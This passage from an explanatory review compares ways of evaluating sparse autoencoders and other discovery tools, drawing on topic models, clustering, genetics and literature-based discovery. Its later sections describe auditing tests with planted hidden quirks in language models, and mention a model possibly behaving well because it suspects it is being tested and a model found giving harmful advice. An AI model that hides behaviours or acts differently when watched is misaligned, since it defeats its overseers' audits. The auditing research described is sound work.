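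Some other SAE studies also searched without an SAE, and they didn't give any of the methods the answers. Movva and colleagues did this for the headlines, Kempf and colleagues for the two versions of Gemini, and Sheshadri and colleagues for planted behaviours. No SAE study appears to include forecasts by outside experts. The closest is Ludwig and Mullainathan's study of judges and mug shots, which didn't use an SAE. They checked whether ordinary people and experts already knew what the algorithm had picked up.

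## How are topic models, clustering and genomic screens judged?

Researchers had to judge exploratory tools without an answer key long before SAEs existed. Social scientists use topic models and clustering to find themes in large collections of text, and geneticists scan whole genomes for variants associated with a disease. Some of these fields' mistakes would be easy to repeat with SAEs.

### Topic models

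A topic model finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents. In the most influential type, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), each topic gives a probability to every word in the vocabulary, and each document is a mixture of topics. Users choose the number of topics but supply no labels. They read the most probable words in each topic and try to name it, much as people name an SAE feature from the texts where it fires. A topic whose most probable words are "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting" is easy to name.

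Researchers used to compare topic models mainly by held-out likelihood, the probability that a trained model gives to the words of documents it hasn't seen. Like an SAE's reconstruction error, this is quick to compute and objective but doesn't involve a reader. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Reading Tea Leaves* that there is no gold-standard list of topics to compare a model with, and designed two tests that rely on people.

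In the word intrusion test, a person sees a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, in random order, and tries to pick the intruder. The intruder is improbable in this topic but probable in another, so people can't spot it just because it's a rare word. Most people quickly pick "apple" from a list with dog, cat, horse, pig and cow. If the topic makes no sense, they have to guess, and are right about one time in six. One topic from the *New York Times* contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of eight people chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic.

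The topic intrusion test checks how well a topic model assigns topics to documents. A person reads a document's title and first few sentences, then tries to pick the one topic out of four that the model gave a low probability for that document. This was easy for the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, and hard for the one called "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

Chang and colleagues trained three types of topic model on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, and had eight online workers do each task. The correlated topic model, which accounts for some topics tending to occur together, generally predicted unseen documents best but did worst on both human tasks. Across all the models, those with higher likelihood tended to have less interpretable topics.

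The correlated model's lead in prediction was small. With 150 Wikipedia topics, it gave the average word about 4% more probability than LDA did, and it had the highest likelihood in only three of the six settings. Its poor result on word intrusion may also be partly an artefact, because an intruder from one topic can seem to belong in a closely related one. So the experiment is better evidence that likelihood doesn't measure what readers care about than that this model's topics were bad.

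### A cheap substitute for readers

Human tests are slow, so researchers looked for a formula that would agree with them. The usual choice became normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how often two words appear close together in a large reference collection of text:

NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] / (−log P(a, b))

Here P(a) is the share of short passages, usually ten words long, that contain word a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both words. The score is 0 if the words are unrelated and 1 if they only ever appear together. Two words that each appear in 1% of passages, and appear together in 0.5%, score 0.74. A topic's coherence combines the scores for all pairs of its top words.

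Earlier studies had found that such scores agreed reasonably well with human judgements of classical topic models like LDA. Researchers kept using NPMI after neural networks replaced those models. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers that introduced neural topic models. All 40 claimed better coherence than earlier models, but none included a systematic human evaluation. About three quarters didn't state which reference collection they had used, although the score depends on it.

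Hoyle and colleagues then made the missing comparison between NPMI scores and human judgments. They trained LDA and two neural models on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, tried 164 settings for each, and kept the version with the highest NPMI. At least 15 people judged each topic, either by word intrusion or by rating how related its words were on a three-point scale. D-VAE, one of the neural models, clearly scored highest on NPMI. People were somewhat better at finding intruders in D-VAE's topics, but they rated LDA's topics higher.

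Across topics, the rank correlation between automated scores and human judgements was between 0.17 and 0.48, depending on the formula and the texts. People agreed with one another much better, with an average correlation of 0.75 between one person's ratings and everybody else's. Hoyle and colleagues also estimated what share of the significant differences between models on an automated score were not significant in human ratings. The share was 31% to 48% for NPMI and about a fifth for the best alternative.

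Topics on which people and the formula disagreed help explain why.

| Some of the topic's top words | NPMI | Human rating (1 to 3) | People who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| earns, otc, rev, qtr, nyse | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| condolences, mourns, heartfelt, deepest | 0.38 | 2.60 | 23% |
| bedroom, bath, taxes, kitchen, broker | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, uninsured | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
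| city, mayor, state, governor | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

NPMI gives high scores to specialised words that nearly always appear together. People said they knew the words in over 90% of cases for LDA and the other neural model, but in only 70% for D-VAE. When Hoyle and colleagues excluded answers from people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's scores rose considerably.

Human tests can also give low scores to useful topics. The second and third topics in the table come from death notices and property listings, which are common types of text in the *New York Times*. Someone exploring the newspaper would want to know about them, yet people found the intruder only slightly more often than they would by guessing. Hoyle and colleagues conclude that evaluators should consider who will use the topics and for what, because there is no generic user.

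In SAE research, reconstruction error resembles held-out likelihood, and the auto-interpretation score, like NPMI, is an inexpensive substitute for human readers. The score may agree with human judgement on one type of SAE but not on the next, especially if researchers use it to choose their SAEs. A feature that looks incoherent to a non-specialist may still be what a specialist is looking for.

Topic models compete with SAEs at finding patterns in text, but the comparison doesn't hold when the aim is to understand a language model. A topic is meant to help a reader, so it has failed if no reader can make sense of it. An SAE feature that people find incoherent may still represent something the model uses. Researchers can test this by changing the feature's value and observing how the model's behavior changes, but there is no comparable experiment for topic models. They also can't read through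 a million features as they can read through 50 topics.

### Clustering

Clusterings are hard to judge because items can resemble one another in many ways. Grimmer and King (2011), in *General Purpose Computer-Assisted Clustering and Conceptualization*, give the example of the White House biographies of the 13 US presidents from Roosevelt to Obama, which can be grouped in 27,644,437 ways. One clustering put Reagan and the two Bushes in one group and everyone else in another. A second separated Roosevelt to Carter from Reagan to Obama. The first might help someone studying the Republican party, and the second someone studying how the presidency has changed.

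Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering: Science or Art?*, ask whether a general scientific procedure could compare clustering algorithms. They think the main obstacle is that nobody can evaluate a clustering without knowing why the user wants it and what they will do with it. They therefore argue that researchers should study clustering in the context of its use, not as a mathematical problem that is the same everywhere.

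Grimmer and King take a similar view and explain what is wrong with two common alternatives. The first measures whether documents are more similar within groups than between them. A high score shows little about whether the groups are useful, because someone could write an algorithm that maximises whatever similarity measure the evaluator picks. The second compares the groups with categories that human coders chose. Coders can sort documents into a few given categories, but Grimmer and King doubt that they can choose the best set.

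Their own tool runs every published clustering method they could find that others had applied to text, along with many more, and places the results on a two-dimensional map, with similar clusterings close together. Points between the known methods represent weighted mixtures of their neighbours. As the user moves a cursor around the map, one clustering gradually changes into another, and the user usually settles on one within 15 to 30 minutes.

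To test whether the chosen clusterings were coherent, Grimmer and King showed people pairs of documents, some from the same group and some from different groups, without saying which. People rated each pair as unrelated, loosely related or closely related. The score was

quality = average rating of pairs from the same group − average rating of pairs from different groups

They compared their clusterings with existing human categories for 200 press releases from Senator Frank Lautenberg, 213 short passages from a speech by President George W. Bush, and 250 news stories from Reuters. Their clustering scored higher on all three sets. For the press releases, the existing categories were 24 that Lautenberg and his staff had written.

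Coherent groups may still not be informative, so Grimmer and King also ran what they call a discovery experiment. They recruited two scholars who had spent months reading their own document collections, one on immigration and the other on media coverage of genetic testing. Each scholar received six clusterings of their documents, two from the map and four from standard algorithms. After studying the clusterings for about half an hour, the scholars compared all 15 possible pairs and chose the more informative clustering in each. For both scholars, one of the clusterings from the map beat all the others.

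This evidence is weaker than it sounds. If all six clusterings had been equally good, one of the two from the map would still have ranked first a third of the time for each scholar, and one time in nine for both. Grimmer and King also spent about an hour choosing the two clusterings from their map, and they don't describe a similar search through the standard algorithms' results. They consider the design biased against them, because the scholars would have chosen better for themselves. That may be true, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of the map from the benefit of an hour of a political scientist's attention. It also measured which clustering the scholars found informative, not what they went on to discover.

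For their last test, Grimmer and King followed up a finding from one clustering of Senator Lautenberg's press releases. A well-known theory by the political scientist David Mayhew holds that members of Congress seek re-election by claiming credit, advertising themselves and taking positions. The clustering had groups for all three, plus a fourth of releases that mocked the other party, such as "Senator Lautenberg Blasts Republicans as 'Chicken Hawks'". They named this category partisan taunting. Lautenberg's office had filed such releases under subjects like civil rights and healthcare, so the pattern did not show in its own categories.

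Grimmer and King did not use the clustering in their next steps, so their results don't depend on whether it was good. Three research assistants classified 500 press releases by hand, agreeing about 83% of the time. From these labels, Grimmer and King estimated that 27% of 64,033 releases from 2005 to 2007 contained taunting. They then predicted that senators would taunt less in states where many voters support the other party, and the data were consistent with this.

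It is less clear whether the tool was needed to find the idea. Someone who read all 200 press releases with Mayhew's theory in mind might well have noticed the insults, and Grimmer and King didn't have anyone try.

Clustering research gives some support to judging SAEs by what people do with them. Grimmer and King also point out that if a user can pick from several clusterings, only the quality of the best one matters. The same could apply to a dictionary in which most features are useless, provided that the user can find the good ones easily. But an SAE user has to search thousands of separate features and verify each promising one, so bad features do take up time.

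Grimmer and King say it makes no sense to ask whether their new categorisation of press releases is true. That is sensible for press releases, and for SAEs used to organise a dataset. But if a feature leads researchers to claim that a model is assuming its user is a woman, that claim is true or false, and anyone who wants to know what the model is doing needs it to be true as well as helpful.

### Guessing genes and scanning genomes

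Questions in genetics have answers, even though nobody knows them beforehand. Researchers have searched for the genes involved in depression in two ways, which roughly match the division between known and unknown concepts.

In a candidate-gene study, researchers choose a gene that seems biologically relevant, then test whether its variants are more common in people with depression. The most popular candidate was a gene that helps transport serotonin. In the early 2000s, Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more strongly associated with depression in people who carried a short version of one part of this gene. Other researchers cited their paper more than 8,000 times. According to the review *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes by 2013, but few groups agreed. When others pooled the results for 26 of the genes, seven reached p < 0.05.

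A genome-wide association study tests very large numbers of common variants across the genome, one at a time, without choosing candidate genes in advance. With a million independent tests at the usual 5% level, about 50,000 variants would pass even if none were associated with the trait. Geneticists therefore require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million, to keep the chance of any false positive in the whole scan at about 5%.

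This strictness costs less than one might expect. The sample needed to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size grows in proportion to

(z + 0.84)²

where z is the number of standard errors that an estimate must reach to pass the threshold. At p = 0.05, z is 1.96, and at 5 × 10⁻⁸ it is 5.45, so the sample has to be about five times as large. That is the price of testing a million variants instead of one. A dictionary with a million features would impose the same fivefold price on somebody who tested every feature against, say, clicks on headlines.

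In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression* (2019), Border and colleagues tested 18 candidate genes that had each appeared in at least ten studies of depression. They registered their main analyses in advance and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They looked at eight measures of depression and at whether stressful circumstances changed each gene's effect.

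For the 16 most-studied variants, this came to 640 tests. The threshold of 0.05/16 corrected for the number of variants but not for the number of ways of testing each one, so about two tests should have passed by chance alone. One did, with a tiny effect on the severity of current symptoms. As a set, the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than other genes. One of them, DRD2, passed a test that combined all its common variants, but only in one of the two samples.

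Border and colleagues conclude that the early hypotheses were wrong and that most of the positive findings were probably false. But the study's senior author, Matthew Keller, says in University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019) that many genetic variants do influence depression, each with a minuscule effect. The review *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* reports that genome-wide studies have since found dozens to hundreds of them.

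Genome scans seem to offer some support for tools that don't need a hypothesis, since experts spent about 25 years proposing plausible genes and were mostly wrong, while indiscriminate scans found real associations. But the scans also had much larger samples and a stricter threshold, which would have improved candidate-gene studies too, if only by exposing the bad guesses sooner. A genome scan also covers most common variants, because their positions are known, whereas an SAE dictionary covers only the concepts it has learned features for. And a language model that proposes a thousand guesses is closer to a scan than to a geneticist with one favourite gene.

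### Lucky findings and second samples

Small studies can report false effects as well as miss real ones. Among 103 studies of genes and environments published between 2000 and 2009, the median sample was 345 people. In the largest scan available to Border and colleagues, the strongest single variant multiplied the odds of depression by 1.044. They calculate that it would take about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that variant, even at p < 0.05.

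In a study of 345 people, that variant's true effect would be only about 0.28 standard errors. To reach significance, the estimate would have to be at least seven times too large, which means an odds ratio of about 1.35 or more. Roughly 6% of such studies would reach significance, compared with 5% if the variant had no effect, and about a fifth of the significant results would point in the wrong direction. Estimates that pass a significance threshold tend to be too large, especially in small studies, and geneticists call this the winner's curse.

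The remedy is to measure the effect again in a sample that was not used to find it. In those 103 studies, 96% of the new findings were significant, but only 27% of the attempts to replicate earlier findings were significant. The failed replications had larger samples than the successful ones, which suggests that many of the original findings were false.

A failed replication can also mislead. Border and colleagues tested the 16 strongest variants from a genome-wide scan in a separate sample, and three passed. They had expected between two and seven to pass, because most of the effects are so small that the typical variant had only a 14% chance of passing even if it was real. Replication is therefore informative only if researchers work out beforehand how often a true finding would pass.

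When SAE users rank thousands of features by how well each predicts an outcome and then report the best scores, those scores tend to be too high, a bias known as the winner's curse. Kantamneni and colleagues saw a mild form of it when they chose SAE probes by validation score. Measuring the chosen features again on new texts would correct the inflated scores.

Replicating the finding with a second SAE is harder. Laboratories that study the same genetic variant look at the same position in the genome, but two SAE dictionaries don't have matching features, as the San Francisco features in Claude 3 Sonnet showed. A researcher can replicate the claim that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks, but a second dictionary may have no equivalent of the feature that suggested it.

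Correcting for the number of tests is also harder for sparse autoencoders than for genomic screens. Genome-wide studies all test roughly the same million variants. Somebody who trains five dictionaries, tries three layers and reports only the dictionary that produced an interesting result has tested far more features than that dictionary contains. They would have to count all of those features to set a valid threshold.

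### Checking the instrument

Border and colleagues' failure to find candidate-gene effects on depression is informative because their data were good enough to reveal such effects. They also tested effects they had good reason to expect, and found that childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by a factor of 1.66. When they simulated a coin toss deciding half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma records, they still had nearly a 100% chance of detecting effects large enough for candidate-gene studies to have detected.

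Geneticists build this kind of check into CRISPR screens. CRISPR cuts DNA at a chosen place, and a screen uses it to disable a different gene in each of many cells. The researchers let the cells grow together for a few weeks and then measure which disabled genes have become rarer. Cells die out when the disabled gene is one they need to survive.

Nobody knows every gene that a given type of cell needs, but some genes, such as those for building proteins, are essential in nearly every human cell. Others are switched off in the cells under study, so disabling them should have no effect. Researchers compile reference lists of both. A working screen should identify the genes on the first list (positive controls) as essential, but not those on the second (negative controls).

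Suppose a screen of 18,000 genes picks out 2,120. If it has found 90% of the positive controls and wrongly picked 2% of the negative ones, the researchers can estimate the number of essential genes, E, from

0.9 E + 0.02 (18,000 − E) = 2,120

This gives 2,000 essential genes. The screen found 1,800 of them, along with 320 false positives. The researchers still don't know which of the 2,120 hits are false, but they know that about 15% are, and that the screen missed about 200 essential genes. If they find these error rates unacceptable, they can change the threshold or repeat the screen.

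The estimate assumes that the controls are typical, but they probably aren't, because genes tend to get onto the reference list by having strong effects in many kinds of cell. A screen that finds 90% of the controls might find a much smaller share of the genes that have a moderate effect, or that only one kind of cell needs.

SAE researchers already have rough equivalents of positive controls. For example, Templeton and colleagues looked for London boroughs in their largest dictionary, and Simon and Zou looked for known protein concepts in theirs. A negative control is also easy to make. For example, researchers could assign the click counts to headlines at random and count how many hypotheses the SAE method still produces.

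The bias may be worse for SAEs than for genes, because the concepts a researcher can list as controls are likely to be ones that already have names. A model also has no equivalent of the 18,000 in the equation. The list of human genes is finite and nearly complete, and any gene a screen misses must be on it. Nobody has such a list of Claude's concepts or knows how long it would be, so a researcher can't use the share of London boroughs that had a feature, about 60%, to estimate how many concepts the dictionary is missing.

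## How can a discovery tool be tested when the answers are unknown?

Researchers can test a discovery tool without knowing every answer by planting an answer, hiding a known one, or checking only the findings the tool proposes. They can also test whether the tool helps people predict what a model will do, or count how many findings it yields for the time and money spent.

### Planting a behaviour

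Researchers can train a model to show a chosen behaviour, then give it to an investigator who doesn't know what the behaviour is. They compare the share of attempts in which the investigator names the behaviour with and without the tool. AuditBench, for example, used an AI agent as the investigator, let it write 25,000 tokens and then make ten predictions, and ran it 16 times on every model with each tool.

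Allowing ten predictions is generous, because an agent that makes ten independent guesses, each with a 5% chance of being right, succeeds about 40% of the time. The comparison without the tool is therefore essential. The score also doesn't penalise false alarms, since one correct prediction and nine wrong ones count as a success. Organisers could measure false alarms by including some models in which they planted nothing.

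The way researchers plant a behaviour can matter as much as the tool. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that nearly all versions of a quirk showed it about equally often. Four white-box tools still did much better on some versions than on others. The tools often did worse when the quirk was part of the model's original training data than when it was added afterwards, the usual approach in such tests. The researchers also tried SAEs but got too little valid signal to include them in the main comparison.

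A model's real problems presumably come from its ordinary training, so a tool that does well on planted quirks may be detecting traces of the planting. Organisers can reduce this risk by using several planting methods and reporting results separately for each.

### Hiding labels that already exist

Researchers can also test a discovery tool by withholding known answers from it. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of DINOv3, an image model. They then looked for the feature that best matched each kind of object in ADE20K, a collection of pictures in which people have outlined and named the objects. The SAEs were trained without the object names.

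One score is coverage, the share of object types whose best feature has an average precision of at least 0.3. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the parts of images with the highest feature values mostly belong to the object. A basic SAE covered 26% of object types, and an improved SAE design covered 58%. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, covered 8%, and k-means clustering covered 3%.

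A larger dictionary has more chances to contain a good match, and the SAE had 16,384 features while principal component analysis had at most 1,024 directions. Dictionary size can't be the whole explanation, because k-means had as many clusters as the SAE had features and did worst. A bigger limitation is that the researchers used the labels to pick the matching feature. High coverage therefore shows that the dictionary contains the concepts, but not that someone without the labels would notice them. Coverage may also be lower for rare concepts. In a second test on photographs of fish, body parts that took up little of the images were much harder to recover.

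Beattie and colleagues tested the step of ranking features on two species of *Heliconius* butterflies that have evolved to look almost identical. Biologists tell them apart by small details. Using only the species names, the researchers ranked features by how well each one separated the two species. A co-author who knows the butterflies then examined the top five features for each of three pairs of subspecies. The highest-ranked feature always matched a detail that experts already use, such as the fringe of the hindwing, and so did 60% to 100% of the top five. The other features could be useless or could be details that no biologist has noticed, and the score counts both as misses.

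### Hiding the future

The field of literature-based discovery searches published papers for connections nobody has made. It began in 1986, when Don Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of circulation in the fingers and toes, because papers connected both to blood circulation. Moreau (2023), in *Literature-based discovery*, criticises how the field tests its tools. Most researchers give a tool only the papers from before a known discovery and check how high it ranks that discovery. They have reused the same few discoveries for three decades, beginning with Swanson's, so developers know the answers while they build their tools.

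A time-split test provides many more answers to check a tool against. Researchers choose a cut-off date, give the tool only what was published before it, and count every connection that first appears afterwards as a discovery. *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery* uses papers up to the end of 2005 and compares the tool's proposals with 1,193,495 pairs of concepts that papers first related between 2006 and 2015. The score combines precision, the share of proposals that match one of these pairs, with recall, the share of these pairs that the tool proposed.

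Most new pairs are not discoveries, however. Moreau's examples of terms that occur together in medical papers include Ebola and professional burnout, a pairing that may well be chance. The test also can't separate a wrong proposal from one that nobody has confirmed yet, as *Neural networks for open and closed Literature-based Discovery* points out. A tool could therefore score lower than others because its correct proposals take longer to confirm.

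The choice of date matters more when the tool includes a language model, because the model's training data may describe later discoveries. *Proof of Time* (2026), a test of how well models judge scientific ideas, uses a cut-off of January 2025 for most models but September 2025 for GPT-5.2, whose training data run to the end of August. *RATIO* (2026), which tests searches for related papers, uses test papers that appeared after every model it evaluates was publicly released. *Hakken* (2026) repeats its test with cut-offs in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020, so that its result doesn't depend on one period.

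The score also depends on how researchers count hypotheses. *Evidence-Grounded Frontier Mapping and Agentic Hypothesis Generation in Nanomedicine* (2026) keeps only the most successful of several hypotheses for each task, and describes the result as an upper bound. If a tool proposes ten hypotheses that each have an independent 10% chance of being right, at least one will be right 65% of the time. But on average nine of the ten will be wrong, and a user may not know which one to believe.

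Researchers could run a time-split test on SAEs with the strange tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins reported in February 2023. Each tool would search GPT-2 without any information about the finding. The language model that writes the feature descriptions would also have to predate the finding, which rules out today's models, so a flaw discovered last month would make a better test.

### Checking candidate findings on new data

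When researchers have no known answer to plant in the data or hide from the tool, they can still check what the tool proposes. They split the data in two, run the tool on one part, and turn each candidate finding into a question that a person or a language model can answer about each text in the other part. The score is precision, the share of candidates that hold up in the second part. Kempf and colleagues did this for differences between two models, using 500 prompts that neither of the two methods they tested had seen.

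Rare behaviours can fail this check even if they are real. Suppose a tool proposes 40 differences between two models. For each one, a judge looks at the prompts where the behaviour appears and records whether the predicted model shows it more. If the models don't differ, the prediction is right half the time. With 40 tests, the threshold for significance drops from 0.05 to 0.05/40, or 0.00125. Even a prediction that is always right then needs at least 10 prompts to pass, since 10 correct out of 10 happens by luck about once in 1,000 tries. A behaviour that appears on fewer than 10 of the 500 prompts, or 2%, can't pass. Kempf and colleagues' finding that one model gave harmful advice would pass, because it applied to 17 prompts and was right every time.

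Precision doesn't measure what a tool missed, as Kempf and colleagues acknowledge. It also favors tools that propose only obvious differences. A tool can raise its precision by describing one true difference in five ways, unless somebody merges the duplicates. Checking differences on new texts from the same source won't expose the source's flaws, because the new texts will share them. For instance, the full stops at the end of the AI-written texts would have passed this check, although they reflect how somebody assembled the dataset more than how AI writes.

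### Predicting the effect of an edit

Some candidate findings are proposed causes of a model's behaviour. If the proposed cause is in the prompt, researchers can edit the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) test interpretability tools this way in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, using a design they call CHIVE.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a piece of code and misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. When an AI agent renamed the parameters a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the names had apparently misled the model.

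In one test, a second agent sees the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates how likely the edit is to change how often a given behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The agent can consult the tool up to five times but can't try the edit. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more, and no if it changed it by 15 or less. The test excludes cases in between to reduce errors due to chance, since the difference between two batches of 30 answers has a standard error of up to 13 points. The score is how much better the agent predicts with the tool than with the conversation alone.

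The correct answers in this test don't depend on whether an explanation sounds convincing. But the test covers only causes that a prompt edit can isolate, and researchers most need interpretability tools for causes that it can't, such as a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested, which may be why it behaved well. The agent is also given the possible cause, so the test measures whether a tool helps the agent judge an explanation, but not whether it helps the agent think of one.

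Karvonen and colleagues argue that thinking of explanations is often the easier part. They took four published cases in which a tool that describes activations in plain language had uncovered the cause of an odd behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two Claude models whose training data ended before the cases were public, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

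That is decent evidence, but it has two weaknesses. First, the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions. One of the causes was that models plan their rhymes ahead, which Lindsey and colleagues had reported in 2025, perhaps early enough to be in the training data of at least one of the Claude models. Second, somebody has to notice a behaviour before anyone can guess its cause. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may help with noticing, for example by flagging unusual conversations in a large collection.

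### Counting findings against cost

Someone deciding whether to use an SAE mainly wants to know whether they would find more with it for the same effort. To test this, organisers give some teams the tool and others the best alternative, and count the verified findings:

gain per hour = (verified findings with the tool − verified findings without it) / hours

Setting up the tool takes time too. Suppose a team needs ten hours to set up an SAE and then makes one verified finding per hour, while a team without one makes 0.6 per hour. The SAE team catches up only after 25 hours, including setup.

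Checking the candidates also costs money:

cost per verified finding = (cost to produce a candidate + cost to check it) / precision

If producing a candidate and checking it cost $1 each, a verified finding costs $2.86 at 70% precision and $3.33 at 60%. Checking can be a large part of the total. In the CHIVE evaluation, the language model that ran one investigation cost about $1.90, including $0.75 for verification. That excludes the cost of running the model under study.

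AuditBench comes close to this design because it gives every agent the same budget, whichever tool the agent uses. But the budget covers only what the agent writes, so reading a long report from a tool uses none of it.

Counting findings gives a trivial one the same weight as an important one, and teams that know the rule may split one finding into several. Organisers can ask judges who don't know which team made each finding to merge duplicates and rate the importance of each finding. The count also depends on the teams' skill, so a result from experienced SAE researchers may not apply to anyone else.

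### Estimating what both tools missed

Suppose tools A and B each propose 40 candidate findings about the same dataset. After verification, 24 of A's and 28 of B's hold up, and 16 findings are on both lists.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 40 | 40 |
| Verified | 24 | 28 |
| Precision | 60% | 70% |
| Verified findings the other tool missed | 8 | 12 |
| Estimated recall | 57% | 67% |

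Recall, the share of all the findings there are to make, needs a total that nobody knows. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a body of water by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and checking what share of the next catch has marks. In *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2013), Webster and Kemp apply this method, called capture-recapture, to two people searching for relevant papers. It works the same way for tools. Of A's 24 findings, B also found 16, or two thirds. If A's findings are a fair sample of everything there is to find, B finds two thirds of everything, so its 28 findings are two thirds of

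N ≈ 24 × 28 / 16 = 42

Together the tools made 36 different findings and missed about 6. Someone who uses B would gain 8 findings by adding A, and someone who uses A would gain 12 by adding B.

The total isn't needed to compare the tools. Both recall figures divide by 42, so B's recall is higher only because B has more verified findings. That lead is weak evidence that B is better. Of the 20 findings that only one tool made, B made 12 and A made 8, and two equally good tools would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. The total is more useful for deciding whether to keep looking.

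The estimate is also imprecise. Webster and Kemp show that the simple formula can be misleading when the numbers are small. Their exact formula for searches of a preset size gives about 8 missed findings, with a standard deviation of about 5. The total is therefore probably between 39 and 50, and B's recall between 56% and 72%.

The estimate also assumes that every finding is equally easy to make and that the tools work independently. Tools that work in similar ways tend to find and miss the same things, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose the dataset holds 84 findings, but half of them involve concepts that neither tool can represent. If the tools do as well as before on the other half, the overlap is the same and the estimate is still 42. B's real recall is then 33%, half the figure in the table.

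Epidemiologists have the same problem when they count infections from several registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns that the doctors who record a diagnosis for the hospital often report the case to the other registers too, and recommends using at least three sources. For discovery tools, a good third source would be quite different from the tools, such as a person reading the texts. Tools with opposite strengths cause the reverse error, because they overlap too little and make the estimated total too large.

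A judge also has to decide which findings match. If A reports "uses more tables" and B reports "uses more pipe characters", the judge may count two findings instead of one. If the judge overlooked 4 of the 16 matches, the estimated total would rise from 42 to 56.

With only one tool, researchers can run it several times and count how often each finding comes up. Many findings that appear only once suggest that more runs would turn up others. *STADS* (2018), which treats finding software bugs like discovering species, uses an estimate of this kind called Chao2:

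total ≥ D + ((m − 1)/m) × Q₁² / (2Q₂)

Here m is the number of runs, D is the number of different findings, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of findings that appeared in exactly one run and exactly two. If ten runs produce 30 different findings, 12 of them once and 6 of them twice, the total is at least about 41. This estimate is only a lower bound, partly because it leaves out concepts the tool can never find.

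### Making the known-task contest fair

Comparisons on known concepts should also give every method the same number of tuning attempts, on tasks that don't count towards the final score, because an SAE or its rivals can win through better preparation. If ten settings of a method are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, the best will score about 1.5 standard deviations above average. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 models, covering six behaviours, for developing their tools. But the published counts for at least two of those behaviours include all the models that show them, even the ones set aside, so any tool they tuned may look slightly too good there.

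Every method should get the same labels, including any labels used to pick an SAE's features or set its steering strength. If the SAE gets no labels, the fair baseline is a prompt or a probe trained on examples written by a language model.

The cost of an SAE should include its training, spread over the tasks it serves. If training costs $10,000 and each task then costs $1, compared with $5 per task with another method, the SAE becomes cheaper after 2,500 tasks. Researchers pay nothing for training if SAEs for their model are already published, but they may have to pay all of it for a new model.

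Users rarely have to choose a single method, so Kantamneni and colleagues' test of whether SAE probes improve a practitioner's existing set of methods is more realistic than comparing SAE probes directly with other methods. To show that an improvement comes from something special about SAEs, researchers should also try adding a different method that needs the same resources, because almost any extra method will sometimes help.

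### One experiment for both criteria

An experiment could judge tools on discovery first and then use the discoveries as known concepts:

1. Collect about 20 text datasets that became public after the training data of every language model in the experiment end. Hide existing labels or plant a pattern in some of them. In a few others, shuffle the outcome, such as clicks, so that there is nothing to find that predicts it.
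2. Split each dataset into parts for searching, tuning and testing. Fix the budget and the rules for verification, and ask outside experts to write down what they expect the teams to find.
3. Assign teams at random to one of three sets of tools. One set holds the best existing methods, such as a language model that reads the texts, clustering and probes. Another adds an SAE to these, and the last adds a different method that costs as much as the SAE. No team sees the same dataset twice.
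4. Have each team submit up to 40 candidate findings, worded so that somebody else could label texts for them.
5. Have people who don't know which team proposed what merge the duplicates and rate their importance. They then label the test texts directly, without using any of the tools, and check each candidate.
6. Turn every verified finding into a detection task. Label new texts for it, and have probes, prompts and SAE features compete under the same rules on labels, tuning and cost.

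The detection tasks would include concepts that only the teams without an SAE found. In AxBench, by contrast, every concept came from the description of an SAE feature. The test would also record whether the SAE led a team to each concept and how well the SAE's best feature detects that concept. If SAEs led teams to many concepts that their features then detected poorly, that would directly support Peng and colleagues' distinction between the two uses.

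Twenty datasets would barely be enough. Suppose adding an SAE yields an average of two more verified findings per dataset, with a standard deviation of four across datasets. The standard error of the average would be about 0.9, so the gain would only just stand out from chance. Testing three sets of tools on 20 datasets would take at least 60 searches, which is a lot to ask of human teams. AI agents could run each search many times, but the results would show how much SAEs help AI agents, and people might use SAEs better or worse.

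## Which methods find the most in text datasets?

An SAE can search any collection of texts, such as headlines, speeches or chatbot answers, for patterns. It works on the numbers a model computes while reading the texts, and that model doesn't have to be the one that wrote them. Researchers have compared SAEs with topic models, phrase counts, clustering and language models that read the texts directly. SAEs clearly won in early 2025 and roughly tied a year later, and much of the change seems to come from better language-model baselines.

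### From embeddings to hypotheses

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) apply their method, HypotheSAEs, to restaurant reviews and political speeches as well as headlines.

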